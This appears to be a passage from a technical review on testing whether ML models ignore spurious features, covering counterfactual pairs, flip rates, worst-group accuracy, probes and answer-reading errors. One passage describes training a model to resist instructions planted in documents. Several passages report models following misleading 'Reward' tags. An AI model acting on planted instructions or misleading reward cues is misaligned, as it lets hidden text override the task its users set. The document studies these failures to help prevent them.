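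An instruction to ignore a feature works reliably only if the model represents that feature separately from the features it should use. Ruthardt and colleagues found that adding text to the finished representations of CLIP and SigLIP, two encoders trained on images with captions, improved retrieval by only 0.02%. Even with training, adding the text early helps. With MAE, a weaker encoder, retrieval reached 41.0% when the text was added after the last layer and 74.9% when it was added throughout the encoder. The van Gogh pictures show the same limit for two attributes that usually occur together.

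The model also needs training examples in which obeying the instruction and ignoring it lead to different answers. SteerViT's training phrases provided such examples, but Jia and Wu's tagged questions didn't. Su and colleagues provided some when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 documents containing stray instructions. They rewarded the model for doing the task and for resisting each distraction. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% on prompts like those in training, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its general ability to follow instructions didn't decline.

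That training teaches the model never to act on commands inside the document, which is a fixed rule like those taught by consistency training. To make the invariance depend on the instruction, a developer would need some examples where the model should ignore the feature and others where it should use it. For the reward tags, the developer would place the tags at random in some prompts and tell the model to ignore them. In other prompts, the developer would tell the model that a reliable checker wrote the tags, and would include questions that it can't answer without them. Jia and Wu didn't try this.

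For a feature as easy to find as a reward tag, it is simpler to delete the tags before the model receives the question.

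## Checking that the invariance holds

Deleting a tag from the input guarantees that the model ignores it. A developer who relies on training or on an instruction has to measure the result instead, in four steps:

1. Build counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the feature.
2. Measure the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the answer changes.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy.
4. Repeat the test with the feature in other forms, strengths and places.

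### Pairs that change more than one thing

A program can move a tag without changing anything else, but most edits have side effects. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

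The model still isn't invariant, because its answer should be the same for both members of a pair. But the comparison affects the choice of remedy, since training this model to ignore gender would probably leave most of the instability in place.

The rewording should change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Resampling the same prompt is too weak a baseline. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits had more effect than resampling, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of rewording. A rewording can also change the meaning slightly, which sets the baseline too high and can hide a real effect.

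Language models that write the pairs also make unintended changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while changing something else. In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the earlier rise came from the corrected typos rather than the opening letter.

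The remedy is to compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, since neither has typos. With this method, several reward models' apparent preference for long answers shrank considerably. The correction is exact only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward separately from the feature. Length may break the first condition, because lengthening an answer can add facts and shortening it can drop them.

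### How many pairs to test

If the true flip rate is p, a developer who tests n independent pairs has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no flips. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest flip rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, so that they don't mistake a run of operations without complications for zero risk.

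| Flips found | Pairs needed to bound the flip rate at 1% | Pairs needed to bound it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

Testing 30 questions with ten wordings of a cue each gives 300 pairs, but these provide less information than 300 pairs from different questions. Gupta and colleagues account for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate margins of error. The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test.

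Testers need to state what they count as a flip. In one of Jia and Wu's tests, Qwen3 gave its highest score to the wrongly tagged option on all 294 questions, yet the reported flip rate was 79% because they counted a flip only where the model had preferred the right answer without the tag.

A flip rate also misses changes in the score that don't change the answer. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender caused only 0.7 percentage points more flips than rewording did. But changing it to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to lower a model's confidence from 50% to 38%. Anyone who uses the scores should therefore compare them pair by pair.

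### Accuracy where the feature misleads

A model that always gives the same answer also has a flip rate of zero, so the test has to measure accuracy too. Worst-group accuracy shows how well the model does where the feature suggests the wrong answer. It needs labelled examples but no edited ones, which avoids the problem of flawed pairs. For a cue, the equivalent is accuracy when the cue names a wrong answer. Accuracy without the cue can't replace this, because Jia and Wu's models did well on untagged questions and still followed the tags.

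A low score doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature, because the rare group may be harder. For example, birds photographed in unusual places might be smaller or partly hidden. Rare groups are also small, so their results are imprecise. If the model gets 45 of 50 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

### Other forms, strengths and places

A model can resist the version of a feature it was trained on and still follow another version. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 on tags containing the word "Reward", then changed the word. The model followed misleading tags on 97% of questions when the word was "Reward", 81% when it was the made-up word "Florp", 55% when it was "Temperature" and 23% when it was "Cost". A developer who tested only "Cost" would have badly underestimated how often the model followed misleading tags.

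They also put the high tag on every option, so that it no longer distinguished one from another. Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% correctly, but Gemma answered only 37% correctly, compared with 84% for a version trained without tags. The tag could therefore disrupt Gemma's answers even when it didn't favour any option.

The result of a check can depend on the spurious feature's strength, because a weak feature may move the model's score without changing its answer. Suppose a faint purple cast adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds of cancer and a strong cast adds 3. If the tissue alone gives log-odds of −2, the model calls the image healthy under the faint cast and cancerous under the strong one. The result can also depend on where the feature appears. In one case, consistency training mostly stopped working when the cues came after the answer options.

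The developer should report the results for each version separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the consistency-training method BCT left the average effect of new cue types on Llama unchanged, but the model followed a planted earlier answer less often (58% of the time, down from 75%) and a misleading argument more often (74%, up from 51%).

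### Why matching averages don't establish invariance

When pairs are hard to make, a developer may want to check only that the model's output is statistically independent of the feature. The training penalties that Veitch and colleagues proposed measure this. But independence concerns group averages, and individual predictions can change while those averages stay the same.

In an invented example, a model judges whether 1,000 film reviews are favourable, and it should ignore the film's genre. It judges 80% of the reviews in each group correctly whatever the genre. Among the rest, it calls a first-person review favourable if the film is a comedy, and any other review favourable if the film is a horror film. Half of the remaining reviews in each group are in the first person.

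| True rating and genre | Reviews | Called favourable | Correct | Answer changes if the genre changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, comedy | 250 | 225 | 225 | 50 |
| Favourable, horror | 250 | 225 | 225 | 50 |
| Unfavourable, comedy | 250 | 25 | 225 | 50 |
| Unfavourable, horror | 250 | 25 | 225 | 50 |

The model classifies half of the reviews in each genre as favourable, so its answer is independent of genre. Its answer is also independent of genre among reviews with the same true rating. Worst-group accuracy is 90%. But changing the genre changes the answer on 200 of the 1,000 reviews, a flip rate of 20%.

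That is the highest flip rate that 90% accuracy allows. Both versions of a review have the same right answer, so every flip means the model is wrong on at least one of them. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, provided the developer measures accuracy on the edited reviews as well as the originals.

Independence alone sets no such limit. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for a predictor with two possible answers, no set of independence conditions puts any bound on

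P(f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))),

the probability that the prediction stays the same when the feature changes from z to z′. Their simplest case sets the output to the feature's value or its opposite according to a fair coin. Each value of the feature then gives each output half the time, but changing the feature always changes the output.

The implication does hold in the other direction, so a model that fails the independence condition for the data's causal structure can't be invariant.

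A real network is unlikely to follow a rule as neatly balanced as the one in the example, so penalizing dependence is still reasonable during training. But a developer has to change the feature to find out how well the penalty worked.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it uses nothing that the feature affects. If the feature affects every part of the input, only a constant predictor is exactly invariant. A developer working with such data will usually have to choose an acceptable flip rate above zero.

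### A feature the model represents but doesn't use

Another indirect check is to train a probe to read the feature from the model's internal representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model depends on it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that this is because the probe and the model are trained separately. The probe can use numbers in the representation that the model's final layer gives no weight.

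Suppose a representation holds two numbers, 0.8 for the shape of a digit and either +1 or −1 for its colour. One model's score is the shape number alone, and another's is the sum of the two. A probe can recover colour perfectly from the representation in both models, but only the second model uses it. If the colour number changes from +1 to −1 and the shape number stays the same, the first model's score stays at 0.8, while the second's falls from 1.8 to −0.2 and its answer flips.

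Researchers apply the same kind of intervention to real networks. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how much worse the model does at its main task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) removes the attention heads in GPT-2 that carry a linguistic property, and compares the damage with that from keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads. A probe's accuracy on a property didn't reflect how much the model relied on it.

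Removing a property can also remove other information, so a drop in performance may overstate the property's importance. Replacing the feature's value with the one from the other member of a counterfactual pair is usually a cleaner test. If the developer can already change the feature in the input, the flip rate measures how much the current task's predictions depend on it, without any probe. Probes are still useful for a shared encoder, because a later task could use a feature that the current one doesn't.

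### Testing both halves of an adaptive invariance

For a task-adaptive model, a low flip rate is only half of the requirement. The developer needs a two-by-two test that changes the feature both where the model is meant to ignore it and where the model is meant to use it. The feature should have no effect in the first setting and its full effect in the second.

The figures in this example are invented. A model can be switched between reading a digit and naming its ink color. The developer shows it 300 digits, each once in red and once in green.

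| Setting | Correct in red | Correct in green | Answer changes with the ink | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the digit | 288 | 288 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Name the ink | 291 | 12 | 3 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

The model passes the first half of the test. It classifies 96% of the digits correctly, and no predictions flipped, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on the flip rate. It fails the second half because it outputs "red" almost every time. A developer who ran only the first half would report a success and miss that the model's invariance to colour is fixed and that the switch doesn't restore the colour information.

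A model can also fail in the opposite way, where it identifies the ink perfectly but the ink still affects how it reads the digit. Using the same images in both halves ensures that only the setting differs.

A feature's full effect is harder to define when the feature is one piece of evidence among several. For example, a reward model's score shouldn't depend on length alone, even when the prompt sets a length limit. The developer can compare the size of the feature's effect with its size in a model trained only for that task, or with people's judgements of the same pairs.

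Yang and colleagues' experiments on two Llama models happen to test both whether a model ignores a feature when it should and whether it uses the feature when it should. When the models decided what care a patient needed, swapping the patient's gender had no more effect than rewording. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the same swap changed the answer 87% of the time in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The models therefore adapted fairly well to the question, although the smaller one missed 13% of the changes it should have made. Tests of consistency training that used only wrong cues checked only whether models ignored those cues, so they did not detect that models also lost the use of correct ones.

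### Choosing settings and reading answers

Choosing settings on the test groups makes the final score too high. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true worst-group accuracy of 80%, and the developer measures each on 50 images. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 90% on average. The developer should choose settings on separate validation data and use the test groups once, at the end. For an adaptive model, the validation score has to reward both ignoring a spurious cue and following a correct one. Gupta and colleagues point out that the score they used to choose learning rates never rewarded a model for following a correct cue.

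They also wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and only 14 of the 27 came true. When predictions fail this often, a tester who decides what counts as success after seeing the results could easily explain away a failure.

Testers often save time by reading a language model's answer from the probabilities of its first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that the model may instead begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found mismatches between the first token and the written answer even when the prompt told the model to start with the option's letter. The effect on scores can be large. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that an early Gemma model's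 accuracy was 30.2% when judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by its written answer.

The problem has persisted since these old models. Gupta and colleagues' first method of reading answers failed to match the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original Llama and 19.7% after BCT. This happened because Llama often wrote "(B)", and the method missed tokens that combined a bracket with a letter. Because the error was larger after training, BCT falsely appeared to make the model follow new types of cue more often. Gupta and colleagues corrected the method and then required it to match the written answer on at least 97% of prompts.

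A faulty measurement can also hide a real dependence. Jia and Wu's Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions followed the misleading tag in 59.7% of its written answers. Measured by first-token probabilities, the rate was only 17.3%, because those probabilities favoured option A on almost every question, wherever the tag was, and A carried the misleading tag on 17.3% of questions. Testers should therefore calculate the flip rate from written answers, and use first-token probabilities to measure smaller shifts only after checking that they agree with the written answers.

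Developers should test the exact version of the model that users will run, because even a routine step after training can change the results. Gupta and colleagues trained small add-on weights and at first merged them into the main model, which rounds the weights. Merging changed the results of 48 of 51 models by more than the tolerance they had set in advance, so they repeated the tests without it.
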